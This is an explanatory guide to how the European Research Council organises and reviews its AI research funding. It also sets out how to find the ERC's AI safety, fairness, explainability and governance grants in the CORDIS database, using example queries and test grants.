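# European Research Council funding of AI research, and how to find its safety and governance grants in CORDIS

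## How the European Research Council organises its funding of AI research

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, is the EU's main funder of "frontier research", which starts from a researcher's curiosity and new ideas and need not have an application in view. It funds projects that researchers devise themselves, mostly for up to five years, at institutions in the EU and in countries associated with the EU's research programme. Its Scientific Council draws up a work programme each year, and the European Commission adopts it. The council has 22 members, according to The Brussels Times' *Independent panel to shortlist future European Research Council leader* (2026). The ERC's money comes from the EU's multi-year research budgets, called framework programmes: FP7 (2007–2013), Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027).

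The ERC funds a fair amount of AI research. In December 2023 the news agency Agence Europe reported on an ERC study of just over a thousand AI projects. In this report, a grant is safety-related if its main research question is how to make AI systems reliable, understandable, fair, aligned with human aims or properly governed. The ERC has no AI safety programme, so readers have to pick these grants out of the whole portfolio, usually through CORDIS, the Commission's public database of projects under the framework programmes. This is difficult largely because of how the ERC takes in and sorts proposals.

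### Researchers choose the topic

Applicants to the European Research Council (ERC) can propose research on almost any topic. The ERC's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026) sets "no predetermined priorities" for research fields. There are few exceptions. For example, proposals on nuclear energy belong to a separate programme, and all ERC research must aim at civil applications.

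Excellence is the sole criterion for the main grants. Reviewers look first at how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is, and also at whether the applicant has the expertise and creativity to carry it out. They do not consider benefit to society. *Practical tips to prepare a proposal* (Bengoetxea, 2026), a set of slides by the coordinator of the ERC's computer science panel, lists as a false rumour the belief that socially or medically relevant proposals stand a better chance.

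A proposal to make language models safer gets no extra credit for that aim. It competes as computer science, law or philosophy against proposals without that aim. The number of safety-related grants is therefore weak evidence about ERC policy, since it depends on what researchers chose to propose and how their peers rated those proposals.

In other parts of Horizon Europe, the Commission chooses the subject in advance and invites consortia of institutions to bid for the work. The programme of b2match's *KETs 2026 EU Brokerage Event*, a meeting for prospective partners, lists one such call for 2027, on developing safe frontier AI.

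### The grants and their sizes

The ERC has five main grants, plus a small top-up for people who already hold one. The European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2027* sets these terms for the 2027 calls:

| Grant | Who can apply | Maximum | Extra on request | Maximum length | 2027 budget and expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Up to 10 years after the PhD | €1.5 million | €1 million | 5 years | €594 million, 373 grants |
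| Consolidator | Over 5 and up to 15 years after the PhD | €2 million | €1 million | 5 years | €618 million, 296 grants |
| Advanced | Established research leaders | €2.5 million | €1 million | 5 years | €798 million, 311 grants |
| Synergy | Groups of two to four lead researchers | €10 million | €4 million | 6 years | €500 million, 48 grants |
| Plus | Outstanding researchers at any career stage | €7 million | None | 7 years | €210 million, 30 grants |
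| Proof of Concept | Holders of ERC grants | €150,000 | None | 18 months | Outside the main calls |

Researchers who move to Europe to take up a Starting, Consolidator or Advanced Grant can ask for €2 million extra instead of €1 million. The extras matter in practice, because the average Starting Grant is larger than the standard maximum. In the latest round, 421 researchers shared €705 million, or about €1.67 million each, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants* (2026).

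The ERC first offered the Plus Grant under its 2026 programme, for projects too large or too risky for a regular grant. Applicants have to explain in a separate "statement of vision" what they would do that a regular grant could not support. The smaller Proof of Concept Grant helps a grant holder take a finding towards the earliest stage of a marketable product. Anyone counting grants should probably count Proof of Concept Grants separately, because each one continues research that the ERC has already funded.

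Because grants vary in size, a share of grants can also differ a good deal from the corresponding share of money. The five main calls for 2027 add up to €2.72 billion and about 1,058 grants. Synergy Grants make up less than 5% of the grants but 18% of the money, so two or three large Synergy projects on AI could shift the total funding for AI while barely changing the number of AI grants.

### How a proposal reaches a panel

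Proposals are judged by 28 panels of outside experts in three domains: 11 panels for physical sciences and engineering (PE), nine for life sciences (LS) and eight for social sciences and humanities (SH). An applicant for any main grant except Synergy must choose a primary panel and may name a secondary one. The applicant also picks keywords, which the ERC calls descriptors, from a numbered list under each panel. Synergy applicants choose only keywords.

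Each proposal first goes to the panel the applicant prefers. If it needs other expertise, it can move to a different panel if both panel chairs agree, or the first panel can keep it and ask members of other panels or outside specialists for extra reviews. For Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, the panel evaluates proposals in two steps. It first reads a five-page outline and the applicant's CV and track record, and selects at most 44 proposals. It then reads those proposals in full and interviews each applicant for about half an hour.

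Each panel's budget is roughly proportional to the total funding requested in the proposals it receives. This is meant to keep success rates comparable across panels, so Bengoetxea tells applicants that they gain nothing by choosing a panel "strategically". When the computer science panel receives more AI proposals, its budget grows without anyone at the ERC having decided that AI deserves more money. Within the panel, AI proposals still compete with those in cryptography, databases and the rest of the field.

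The keywords steer a proposal towards suitable reviewers and help determine whether it needs a cross-panel review. Panel members do not see them after that. According to Bengoetxea, the keywords show applicants what expertise a panel has and are not research priorities.

### Where AI proposals go

Most research on AI methods belongs in PE6, Computer Science and Informatics. The August 2026 panel list, the European Research Council's *Primary Panel Structure*, describes its scope as theoretical and experimental computer science, information processing and intelligent systems. Of its 14 current keywords, these are the most useful for finding safety-related work:

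- PE6_4: theory of computation, semantics of computation, formal methods
- PE6_6: security, privacy, cryptology
- PE6_8: artificial intelligence, including autonomous agents and ways of representing knowledge
- PE6_9: machine learning, neural networks and the statistical processing of data
- PE6_10: natural language processing, large language models and other foundation models

Computer vision (PE6_11) and human-computer interaction (PE6_12) also take in a good deal of AI.

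AI that acts on the physical world fits naturally in PE7, Systems and Communication Engineering, because the panel's keywords include control engineering, human-machine interfaces and robotics. Mathematicians who work on the theory of learning may prefer PE1, which has a keyword for the mathematics of computer science, data science and AI.

In the life sciences, the most relevant panel is LS7, which covers the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of human diseases, including digital medicine. An earlier version of the keyword list, still on the website of the Association of ERC Grantees, is more explicit, with an LS7 entry for medical applications of artificial intelligence next to one for medical ethics.

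Research on how AI affects people and institutions is spread across five panels in the social sciences and humanities. SH1 covers economics, finance and management, so a study of AI and wages would go there. SH2 covers political science, international relations and law. SH3 covers sociology, social psychology, education and communication studies, and SH4 covers cognitive science, psychology and linguistics. SH5 covers philosophy and literary studies, but the earlier list divided philosophy among three panels, with ethics in SH5, philosophy of mind and epistemology in SH4, and political and legal philosophy in SH2.

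Some keyword numbers have changed since the earlier list, so using a number from one year's list to search another year's grants can return the wrong subject without warning. Artificial intelligence has moved from PE6_7 to PE6_8, and machine learning from PE6_11 to PE6_9. PE6_7 now covers databases and information retrieval, and PE6_8 previously covered computer graphics and vision.

In September 2026 the ERC announced a new panel on the fundamentals of AI. According to the European Research Council's *ERC to introduce evaluation panel on the fundamentals of AI* (2026), AI has become a major and fast-growing area of computer science, and AI-related proposals make up a "significant share" of what PE6 receives. The August 2026 panel list for the 2027 calls does not include the new panel, and Bengoetxea's slides show the present structure running from 2025 to 2027, so the first proposals to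 the new panel will probably come in 2028 or later. The word "fundamentals" suggests that the panel will cover theory and methods, which would leave lawyers and philosophers who study AI in their current panels, but this is an inference from the panel's name and not a published rule.

### Six safety and governance terms, and their likely panels

Six terms cover most safety-related research, and none of them appears in the PE6 keywords. Any match between a term and a panel is therefore inferred from the panel's scope, and applicants could often make a good case for a different panel.

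- Verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking, that a system meets a precise specification, such as that a braking controller always reacts within a set time. A project on it would probably enter PE6 under formal methods, or PE7 if the system is a robot or a controller.
- Explainability is the study of how to give people an accurate and usable account of why an AI system produced a particular output. PE6 is the likely panel for new techniques, LS7 for a project on diagnostic tools that doctors can question, and SH4 for experiments on what people actually understand from an explanation.
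- Fairness research asks how to keep a system's decisions and errors from putting people at an unjustified disadvantage because of traits such as sex or ethnic origin. Work on algorithms would go to PE6, work on discrimination law to SH2, and studies of how a welfare office uses a scoring system to SH3.
- Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users really intend, including where their instructions or the training signal fail to capture it. This is PE6 territory, under artificial intelligence, machine learning or language models, although a project on whose values a system should follow could enter SH5.
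- AI ethics examines what people owe one another when they build and use AI, and what AI does to values such as autonomy and privacy. It belongs most naturally in SH5.
- AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and standards through which societies steer the development and use of AI. The likely panel is SH2, with SH1 for work on markets and competition.

Every project that the ERC funds goes through an ethics review, separate from the scientific evaluation, and artificial intelligence is one of the headings in that review. A biologist who uses machine learning on patient data may have to answer questions under that heading, even though the project is not research on AI ethics.

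### Why a panel code cannot identify safety research

The ERC dashboard, the council's searchable table of funded projects, can filter by panel, but filtering by PE6 also returns projects that are not about AI. For example, the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) includes a PE6 project called "Secure Wide-Area Positioning", by Srdjan Capkun at ETH Zurich. Judging by its title, the project is security research about location and is unrelated to AI. Narrowing the search to security would not remove it.

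The same filter also misses much relevant work in SH2, SH5, PE7 and LS7. A project's title does not always indicate its panel. The 2025 list places Michel Bierlaire's "Combinatorial Optimization for Behavioral Response Analysis" in SH7, which covers human mobility, environment and space, and few people looking for optimisation research would start there. The filter also misses Synergy projects, because their applicants do not choose a panel.

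Even if every grant had keywords, they would not be enough to identify safety research. A project to train neural networks faster and a project to prove that networks cannot fail in certain ways can both be classified under machine learning. Only the second is safety-related, but neither code records the research question that distinguishes them.

Panel codes can still help narrow a search. An SH2 project with "artificial intelligence" in its title is more likely to be about governance than a PE6 project with the same words. But SH2 also includes projects in which political scientists use AI as a tool, for instance to sort thousands of parliamentary speeches, and the earlier keyword list had an SH2 entry for big data in political and legal studies. Readers have to check the abstract to tell whether a project studies AI governance or only uses AI.

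## What the ERC's own reviews of its AI projects found

Staff at the ERC's executive agency, which manages its grants, read through a large number of project records to find the ones about AI and drew up a list in 2023. Three reports use that list. The ERC's *Foresight* (2023) surveyed the researchers on it. A mapping of the whole list followed in March 2024, with a summary on the ERC's web page *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*. Nascimento, El Mjiyad and colleagues (2026) studied the health projects more closely in *ERC Frontier Research for Artificial Intelligence in Health*. None of the reports was designed to count safety-related grants, but they are the best guide to how much AI research the ERC funds and how hard that research is to identify.

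### How the ERC built its list

The ERC searched for AI-related terms in the titles, abstracts and keywords of all 14,829 projects it had funded up to 31 March 2023, including Proof of Concept Grants. About 1,453 projects matched, or roughly one in ten. Its scientific and ethics officers suggested more projects, and others came from Mapping Frontier Research, the ERC's internal system for classifying projects by discipline, topic and method. Staff then checked the candidates against abstracts, project reports, results and grant agreements, which left 1,046 projects held by 1,034 researchers. The total is 1,048 in the two later reports.

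If all 1,046 projects had been keyword hits, 72% of the hits would have passed the check. The true figure is lower because some of the projects came from staff suggestions or the classification system. If those sources supplied 100 of the projects, for example, only 946 hits passed, or 65%. The 2023 report does not give the actual number. Even in the best case, about 400 projects matched an AI term but did not make the list. Anyone who runs a similar search without checking the results can expect at least that much noise.

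The ERC defined AI broadly, as machines or agents that observe their environment, learn, and then act intelligently or propose decisions. The definition covers machine learning, expert systems built on logical rules, and statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation. A project could qualify by developing AI, using it in a concrete application, or studying its effects. The list can therefore include both an astronomer who sorts stars with machine learning and a computer scientist who works on the theory of neural networks. The 2023 report does not break the list down into these three groups, so it does not show how many projects are in the last one, where most governance research would be.

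The ERC says the list is "not exhaustive", and it probably has bigger gaps in some fields than in others. The additions from Mapping Frontier Research included projects from factsheets on the environment, digital policy and health. The ERC had fewer ways to find, for example, a legal scholar's project whose abstract is about automated decisions but doesn't mention AI.

An earlier ERC count found a smaller share of AI projects. When the ERC classified 6,707 projects funded under Horizon 2020, it found that roughly 10% dealt with the digital transition and half of those focused on AI, according to Silicon Republic's *ERC maps out the 6,707 research projects it funded under Horizon 2020*. That is about 5%, or some 335 projects. The 2024 mapping puts the share above 10% in every year from 2015, a period that covers most of the same programme. The most likely reason for the difference is that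 the 2024 mapping used a broader definition, which included many projects that only use AI.

### The size and make-up of the AI portfolio

The ERC puts the 1,048 AI projects at about 7% of everything it funded from 2007 to 2022. Their total budget was €2.01 billion, or about €1.9 million each. (The ERC's web page gives the total as "€ 2 010 billion", a slip for million.)

AI projects make up 7% of all ERC projects, but their share has been above 10% every year since 2015 and reached nearly 15% in 2021, so they must have been rare in the early years. For example, if half of all ERC projects date from 2015 or later, and AI made up 12% of those, that half would include about 890 of the 1,048 AI projects. AI would then make up only about 2% of the earlier half. The recent shares are therefore a better guide than the 7% average to how much AI research the ERC funds now.

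The ERC also reports a growth rate of 21.59% for AI's share between 2013 and 2021, but this doesn't fit well with the other figures, whether it is a yearly rate or the total growth over the period. If it is yearly, the share was about 3% in 2013 and, with steady growth, would not have passed 10% until around 2019. If it is the total, the share was already about 12% in 2013.

*Measuring the ERC's impact on AI Research*, a summary by SwissCore, Switzerland's research office in Brussels, lists the leading fields for AI projects in each domain. These are computer science in the physical sciences and engineering, and neuroscience and research on disease in the life sciences. In the social sciences and humanities, AI projects tend to be in cognitive science, psychology and linguistics, and many use AI to study language or the mind. A large number of AI projects in that domain would therefore not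 be evidence of much research on AI governance.

SwissCore also reports that Starting Grants account for the most AI projects, while Synergy Grants have the highest share of projects that involve AI. Filtering by panel excludes Synergy projects.

A chart in the 2023 report breaks down the 300 people who answered the ERC's survey by domain: 50% physical sciences and engineering, 29% social sciences and humanities, 18% life sciences and 3% Synergy. It can be mistaken for a breakdown of the whole portfolio because it appears right after the description of the 1,046 projects, and the ERC describes the percentages as shares of "total respondents" only further on. Applying the 29% to the whole portfolio would give about 300 AI projects in the social sciences and humanities, but that estimate would be sound only if researchers in every domain had answered at the same rate, and the report does not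 give response rates by domain.

The 2024 mapping also links projects to areas of EU policy. A notice on an Austrian research portal, *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024), gives 238 projects for health and 219 for the green transition, or about 23% and 21% of the portfolio. SwissCore lists the other areas as agriculture and ecosystems, democracy, the workplace, and justice and law, but gives no counts for them. Of all these areas, democracy, the workplace, and justice and law matter most for AI governance. Chapter three of the full report, *Mapping ERC Frontier Research Artificial Intelligence*, covers the policy areas. A count for justice and law could still include projects that only use AI, for example in software for searching court rulings.

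### Projects that raise ethical questions and projects that study them

Readers looking for research on AI ethics may well turn first to the last chapter of the 2024 mapping, which is about ethics. The ERC's abstract describes the chapter as an analysis of AI projects that "pose" pressing ethical, legal and social questions. SwissCore at one point describes the projects as ones that "address" such questions, but a project can pose a question without addressing it.

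Two projects from the health report show the difference. In AI-PREVENT, Andrea Ganna at the University of Helsinki uses nationwide records of medication, diagnoses and family risk to predict heart and metabolic disease. This raises privacy questions, but the research question is medical. In XAI, Fosca Giannotti at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa studies how to make machine learning models transparent and reveal unfairness in them. Only XAI is a safety-related grant, although AI-PREVENT may well need more attention from an ethics reviewer.

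The ERC's ethics review covers how researchers will carry out a project, whatever its subject. Applicants fill in a checklist of ethics issues and explain how they will handle them. After the scientific evaluation, ERC staff decide whether outside ethics experts need to screen the proposal, and the most serious or complex cases get a longer assessment. According to the ERC's *Ethics guidance*, the process ends with an "ethics clearance" before anyone signs the grant agreement. The ERC can also require researchers to appoint an ethics adviser or board, and in exceptional cases to change the research.

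Ethics issues are too common in proposals to indicate that a project researches ethics. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) examined 2,632 ERC proposals selected for funding between 2017 and 2019. Only 44.3% raised no issues or had already dealt with them adequately. The rest received conditional clearance, and experts found 6,912 issues in them, compared with the 2,826 that applicants had listed. Across the ERC and the EU fellowship and training schemes in the study, the most common issues concerned human participants, personal data, animals and work outside the EU.

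Buljan and colleagues do not list AI among the categories of the Horizon 2020 checklist, though it is a category today. A record that a project funded in those years had an ethics issue would therefore usually not show whether the issue related to AI.

### AI projects in health

The health report covers 238 projects with a total budget of about €450 million. Leaving out Synergy Grants, Nascimento and colleagues count 101 projects in the physical sciences and engineering, 91 in the life sciences and 38 in the social sciences and humanities. That leaves eight, presumably the Synergy projects. They also give the number of projects in each of the leading panels:

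| Panel | Field | AI projects in health |
|---|---|---|
| LS7 | Prevention, diagnosis and treatment of human diseases | 50 |
| PE6 | Computer science and informatics | 48 |
| PE7 | Systems and communication engineering | 21 |
| SH4 | The human mind and its complexity | 19 |
| LS2 | Integrative biology | 12 |
| PE4 | Physical and analytical chemical sciences | 10 |
| PE8 | Products and processes engineering | 10 |
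| LS4 | Physiology in health, disease and ageing | 6 |
| LS9 | Biotechnology and biosystems engineering | 6 |
| SH2 | Institutions, governance and legal systems | 6 |
| SH3 | The social world and its interactions | 6 |

Only a fifth of these projects are in PE6, the computer science panel, so searching that panel alone would miss the rest. SH2 and SH3, the first panels to check for research on how hospitals and health authorities should govern AI, have 12 projects between them, and some of those may well use AI as a tool.

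The ERC's own subject labels are not much better as a filter. The ERC counts all the health projects in Mapping Frontier Research as AI projects, but only 34% have "artificial intelligence" as a discipline label and a little over 45% have "machine learning" as a topic label. These figures exclude Proof of Concept Grants. Explainability, bias and ethics are not among the most common topics.

Nascimento and colleagues examined 59 of the projects in depth, all from Horizon 2020, giving priority to those closest to practical use. Eighteen of the 59 were Proof of Concept Grants, which together received only about 3% of the sample's funding. The sample includes both Giannotti's XAI and Ben Glocker's MIRA project at Imperial College London. MIRA developed more robust and reliable ways for machine learning to analyse medical images. It is hard to classify because it is safety-related if its main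 question is how to make the software reliable, but probably not if its main question is how to detect disease better.

When the ERC (2026) announced the report, it said such projects can help put the EU's AI Act into practice, since the act treats most medical AI software as high-risk. That claim is about how others might use the results, and it does not mean that all 238 teams study how to make AI trustworthy.

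The health report came out in March 2026 but covers projects only up to the ERC's 2022 calls, because it uses the same list as the 2024 mapping. Researchers wrote the proposals for those calls before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither report would show any later shift towards research on the safety of large language models.

### What grant holders think about the risks

The 2023 survey went to all 1,034 researchers on the list in October and November of that year, and 300 replied, a response rate of 29%. It asked what AI would do to science by 2030. The following shares of respondents thought each of these outcomes likely or highly likely:

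- 93% expected that using AI in science would require ethical guidelines, for instance on privacy, fairness and misuse.
- 79% expected intrusive, manipulative or discriminatory uses of AI, such as mass surveillance.
- 71% expected a lack of transparency and replicability, the "black box" problem.
- 71% expected a greater risk of bias in data or models.
- 64% expected a greater risk of misuse, for instance to create biological hazards or lethal drugs.

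Concern about these problems was clearly widespread among respondents, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey cannot show how many respondents were working on the problems, since a chemist who is very worried about black-box AI, for example, may hold a grant to design catalysts.

For the health report, Nascimento and colleagues asked the grant holders of 35 projects for interviews, and 20 agreed. Most of the 35 projects were shortlisted because they had led to a licence, a company, a product or further funding, so the interviewees tended to focus on the problems of getting AI into clinics.

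Alina Solomon of the University of Eastern Finland described opaque models that predict well but rely on details with no medical meaning, such as the year in which a patient was referred to a clinic. Such a model can fail when used at another hospital, and nobody will know why. Other interviewees warned that narrow data can cause bias, so a system trained on patients in Central Europe may not work well in Southern Europe. Ines Thiele of the University of Galway asked who is accountable for the harm when a doctor follows a bad AI recommendation or ignores a good one.

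Paolo Fiorini of the University of Verona, who works on surgical robots, said that a robot could improve by learning from the data it collects, but that its makers cannot improve its code once regulators have certified it. Glocker raised a similar problem. When software stays fixed, its training data goes out of date, and someone has to decide when to retrain it.

The interviewees' words are also useful as search terms. They talked about validation, generalisation, human oversight, "stress testing" and contestability, meaning a patient's ability to challenge a decision. A medical researcher could describe a safety-related project entirely in those terms, and a search for "explainability", "fairness" or "alignment" would not find it.

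## How to search CORDIS for safety and governance grants

CORDIS holds more than 150,000 projects from the EU's framework programmes since 1984, according to CORDIS's guide to its own site. Judging by the ERC's own count of its projects, only about one in ten is an ERC grant. A search has to pick out the ERC records, then the ones about AI, and then the ones about safety or governance. This takes six steps:

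1. Choose the Projects collection. CORDIS also holds news, publications and project reports, and one project can appear many times among them.
2. Restrict the search to the ERC, either by programme code or by call identifier (the code of a funding round).
3. Add terms for AI.
4. Add terms for one safety or governance subject, such as fairness.
5. Read the abstracts, which CORDIS labels "Objective", and keep only the safety-related grants.
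6. Export the results, and note the exact query and the date.

The menu at the side of the search page covers the first two steps. "Expert search", next to the search box, then shows the query CORDIS generated from those choices. Editing that query is easier than typing the field names from memory.

Without an account, users can download only the current page of results, at most 50 at a time. Registered users can extract the full results as CSV, XLSX, JSON or XML, according to CORDIS's download instructions, and the files stay available for 24 hours. Results that mix projects with news or other collections can be extracted only as XML, with a separate file for each record. Registered users can also save a query and get weekly emails about new matches, according to CORDIS's list of services.

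### Restricting the search to the ERC

Other EU programmes fund research on the same subjects. For example, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and mobility, fund AI-COURTS, a project that looks very much like an ERC grant on AI governance and is described in CORDIS's *Shaping the future of AI in the courts*. NL4XAI, a project to train 11 early-stage researchers in explainable AI, isn't an ERC grant either. It is described in CORDIS's *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions*.

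Project records give these codes for the ERC:

| Framework programme | ERC programme code | Example of a call identifier | Panel in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP7 | FP7-IDEAS-ERC | ERC-2010-AdG_20100224 | Yes, in the topic code |
| Horizon 2020 | H2020-EU.1.1. | ERC-2018-ADG | No |
| Horizon Europe | HORIZON.1.1 | ERC-2025-COG | No |

The Horizon 2020 code includes the full stop at its end, unlike the Horizon Europe code, which has none. The FP7 programme code comes from another website's copy of the record for *Statistical machine learning for complex biological data*, so it is worth checking against a live FP7 record.

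Searching by call identifier avoids that problem, because `ERC-*` should match the calls of all three programmes. The identifier also shows the type of grant, such as ADG for an Advanced Grant or COG for a Consolidator Grant. This is useful for Horizon Europe records, which give the funding scheme only as "HORIZON ERC Grants". FP7 identifiers spell the code "AdG" and add a date, so a search for `ERC-*-ADG` may miss them. Restricting the search either way still includes Proof of Concept Grants.

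Only FP7 records identify the panel. The code for an Advanced Grant in computer science is ERC-AG-PE6, as in CORDIS's *ERC Advanced Grant*, but some of these codes are unreliable. CORDIS's *ERC Starting Grant* page for PE6 is titled "Computer science and informatics" but describes engineering, while its page for PE5 is titled "Materials and Synthesis" but describes informatics and intelligent systems. The ERC probably renumbered its panels after the first call. Some later codes also include the year, such as ERC-CG-2013-PE6, so no single code finds every FP7 grant in computer science.

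### How CORDIS matches words

CORDIS treats a space between two words as AND, so a search for `fairness algorithms` finds records that contain both words, in any order. Its search guide lists three operators, which CORDIS applies in the order NOT, AND, OR. A search for `'machine learning' AND fairness OR ethics` therefore finds records with both "machine learning" and "fairness", plus every record that mentions ethics, even if it has nothing to do with AI. An ERC restriction at the start of the query would not apply to those ethics records.

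Parentheses solve both problems, as in `'machine learning' AND (fairness OR ethics)`. They can be nested up to two levels deep, but the queries below need only one level.

CORDIS also reduces most words to a root before comparing them (stemming), so a search for "sustainable" finds "sustain" and "sustaining" too. Similarly, "explainable" may match "explain", and "fairness" may match "fair". This makes "explainable" an imprecise search term, because researchers in every field write that they will explain something. A search for explainable AI could return a biology project that uses machine learning to explain how cells move.

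Quotation marks keep words together and in order, but CORDIS still reduces each word to its stem. It treats "sustainable agriculture" as "sustain agricultur", so it would treat "explainable AI" as something like "explain ai". Searching for the quoted phrase is still far narrower than searching for "explainable" alone.

Stemming can also make a search miss related words. CORDIS shortens "education" to "educ", and it may well shorten "explanation" to "explan", which would not match "explain". "Verify" and "verification" may also have different stems. Because stemming changes only the ends of words, a search for "fairness" will not find "unfair". The safest search lists the noun, the verb and the negative form separately.

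Wildcards usually make this problem worse. An asterisk stands for any number of characters and a question mark for exactly one. CORDIS does not stem a search word that contains a wildcard, so `educat*` misses records where CORDIS has stored "education" as "educ". `explainab*` would probably find nothing in English text if CORDIS has stored words like "explainability" as "explain". Wildcards work well in fields that CORDIS does not stem, such as project numbers and call identifiers.

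### A full query for verification

This query searches for ERC grants on verifying AI systems, using the syntax in CORDIS's guide. It should go into the search box as a single line.

```
contenttype='project' AND language='en'
AND relations/associations/programme/code='FP7-IDEAS-ERC','H2020-EU.1.1.','HORIZON.1.1'
AND ('artificial intelligence' OR AI OR 'machine learning' OR 'deep learning' OR 'neural network' OR algorithmic)
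AND (verification OR verify OR 'model checking' OR 'formal methods')
```

- `contenttype='project'` selects the Projects collection.
- `language='en'` selects English records. CORDIS normally searches in every available language, and "ai" is a very common word in Italian, where it means "to the".
- The programme clause restricts the search to the ERC. The commas separate alternatives, as they do in one of the guide's own examples. To use call identifiers instead, replace the clause with `/project/relations/associations/relatedMasterCall/call/identifier='ERC-*'`.
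- The AI clause needs several terms because many abstracts never contain the full phrase "artificial intelligence". "Neural network" will also bring in some neuroscience.
- The last clause holds the terms for verification, and is the only part that changes from one subject to the next.

CORDIS's filter for fields of science is not a safe replacement for the AI clause. According to CORDIS's *Semi-Automatic Project Classification*, software assigns up to five fields to each project, and people check only some of the results. FUN2MODEL, an ERC grant on verifying machine learning, has no field on its record, so the filter would miss it.

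The AI clause should remove most verification projects unrelated to AI, such as QUAREM and MOPSA. QUAREM is an FP7 grant whose CORDIS objective covers model checking (automatically testing a system against a specification) for hardware, software and biology. LIP6's *ERC Projects* describes MOPSA as a platform for verifying computer programs.

The harder false hits match both clauses. For instance, a climate scientist may use machine learning to forecast rainfall and then verify the forecasts against measurements. Adding `NOT climate` would remove that project, but also a project that verifies neural networks with a climate model as the test case. It is usually better to leave such hits in and reject them by hand.

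### Terms for the other subjects

To search for another subject, replace the last line of the query.

**Explainability**

```
AND ('explainable AI' OR 'explainable artificial intelligence' OR 'interpretable machine learning' OR 'black box')
```

Searching for the phrases excludes many projects that merely "explain" something. A broader version, `(explain OR explanation OR interpretability OR transparency)`, would find more relevant grants, but you would have many more results to read. "Interpretability" may match "interpretation", which is common in history and law, and "transparency" may match "transparent", which would bring in research on glass and other materials.

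**Fairness**

```
AND (fairness OR unfair OR discrimination OR discriminatory OR 'algorithmic bias')
```

This search will also return projects by economists who use machine learning to study fair wages, and projects whose researchers promise "FAIR data", a common standard for making research data easy to find and reuse. In physics and neuroscience, "discrimination" often means telling two signals apart. Searching for "bias" alone would return even more irrelevant projects, because every field that uses statistics has to deal with bias.

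**Ethics and law**

```
AND (ethics OR ethical OR legal OR judicial OR 'rule of law' OR accountability OR 'AI governance' OR 'algorithmic regulation')
```

The clause leaves out "law" and "regulation" because "law" would match the laws of physics and "regulation" would match gene regulation, which many biologists now study with machine learning. It will still return some irrelevant grants, such as those to legal historians who use AI to read old court records.

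**Safety and alignment**

```
AND ('AI safety' OR 'AI alignment' OR 'value alignment' OR 'human oversight' OR trustworthy)
```

Terms such as "safety" and "alignment" especially need to be searched as part of a phrase. Even with an AI clause, "safety" alone would find projects that predict the side effects of drugs, and "alignment" would find sequence alignment, a standard way of comparing DNA or proteins. "Alignment" could also find a relevant project by accident, such as JUDGEASSIST, an ERC grant on AI in courts whose abstract uses "aligned" twice, once about European rule of law values.

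One grant can match several of these queries. FUN2MODEL contains "verification", "fairness" and "black-box", so it could appear in three sets of results, and adding up the hits from each query would count it three times. Exporting each set, combining them and removing duplicates by project number avoids this.

### Testing a query on known grants

Before relying on a query, you can check that it finds grants that clearly belong in the results by adding a project's acronym to the end, for example `AND /project/acronym='FUN2MODEL'`. If nothing comes up, you can delete the other clauses one at a time until the project appears. The last clause deleted is the one to fix. Acronyms need exact spelling because CORDIS does not stem them. If several projects share an acronym, you can use `/project/id=` with the project number from the record's web address.

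Four grants make a useful test, because their abstracts use quite different words:

- **FUN2MODEL** is an Advanced Grant from the 2018 call, based in Oxford. CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents* gives its programme as H2020-EU.1.1. The project develops ways to guarantee that decisions based on machine learning are safe, robust and fair.
- **XAI**, the Pisa project on explaining opaque AI systems, comes from the same call and has the same programme code, as CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making* confirms.
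- **COHUBICOL** is an Advanced Grant from the 2017 call, led from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. It studies what happens to legal protection when law relies on machine learning or blockchain. Its CORDIS record has the Horizon 2020 code too.
- **JUDGEASSIST** is a Consolidator Grant from the 2025 call, under HORIZON.1.1 on CORDIS. It is drawing up principles and technical standards for AI systems that assist judges. Trinity College Dublin, which hosts it, also lists the ERC as its funder.

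Each of them would slip through a search that looks reasonable:

| Grant | AI terms in the record | Safety or governance terms | A search likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUN2MODEL | "AI", "machine learning", "deep learning" | "verification", "robustness", "fairness" | `'artificial intelligence' AND 'formal verification'` |
| XAI | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" | "explain", "explanation", "black box", "unfair" | `'explainable AI'` |
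| COHUBICOL | "machine learning", "algorithmic regulation" | "Rule of Law", "legal protection" | `AI AND ethics` |
| JUDGEASSIST | "AI" | "judicial", "rule of law" | `'machine learning' AND fairness` |

'Black box' belongs in the explainability query because 'explainable AI' alone can miss relevant grants such as XAI. XAI's description and abstract never use the word "explainable", and the phrase "meaningful explanations of opaque AI/ML systems" would not match 'explainable AI' even after stemming. COHUBICOL and JUDGEASSIST are plainly about AI governance, but neither abstract mentions ethics, so searching abstracts for 'ethics' would miss them.

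These four grants helped shape the queries above, so they serve more as a check for mistakes than as an independent test. A fairer test would use a grant that didn't influence the choice of terms, such as RecodingJustice, an ERC project on generative AI in criminal justice in Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. CORDIS describes the project in *How generative AI is changing criminal justice*. If the ethics and law query misses it, 'criminal justice' could be added to the query, and the next test would then need a different grant.

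### Other ways to search

CORDIS is the best place to combine many search terms, but three other tools can fill some of its gaps.

| Tool | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ERC dashboard | Finding a grant's panel | Simpler text search |
| Bulk files | Exact word searches and counts of all ERC grants | Needs a spreadsheet or some programming |
| ERC Research Information System | The ERC's own subject labels | Needs an EU Login account |

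The ERC dashboard has filters for grant type, country, region, domain, panel and year. The European Research Council's *ERC dashboard* guide explains how to search the abstracts and export the results to Excel. The dashboard handles searches of more than one word differently from CORDIS. The European Research Council's *ERC dashboard Quick start guide* (2024) warns that `big data` without quotation marks finds every project with either word. CORDIS would require both. A list of synonyms without quotation marks might therefore work on the dashboard, but there is no obvious way to require both an AI term and a safety term.

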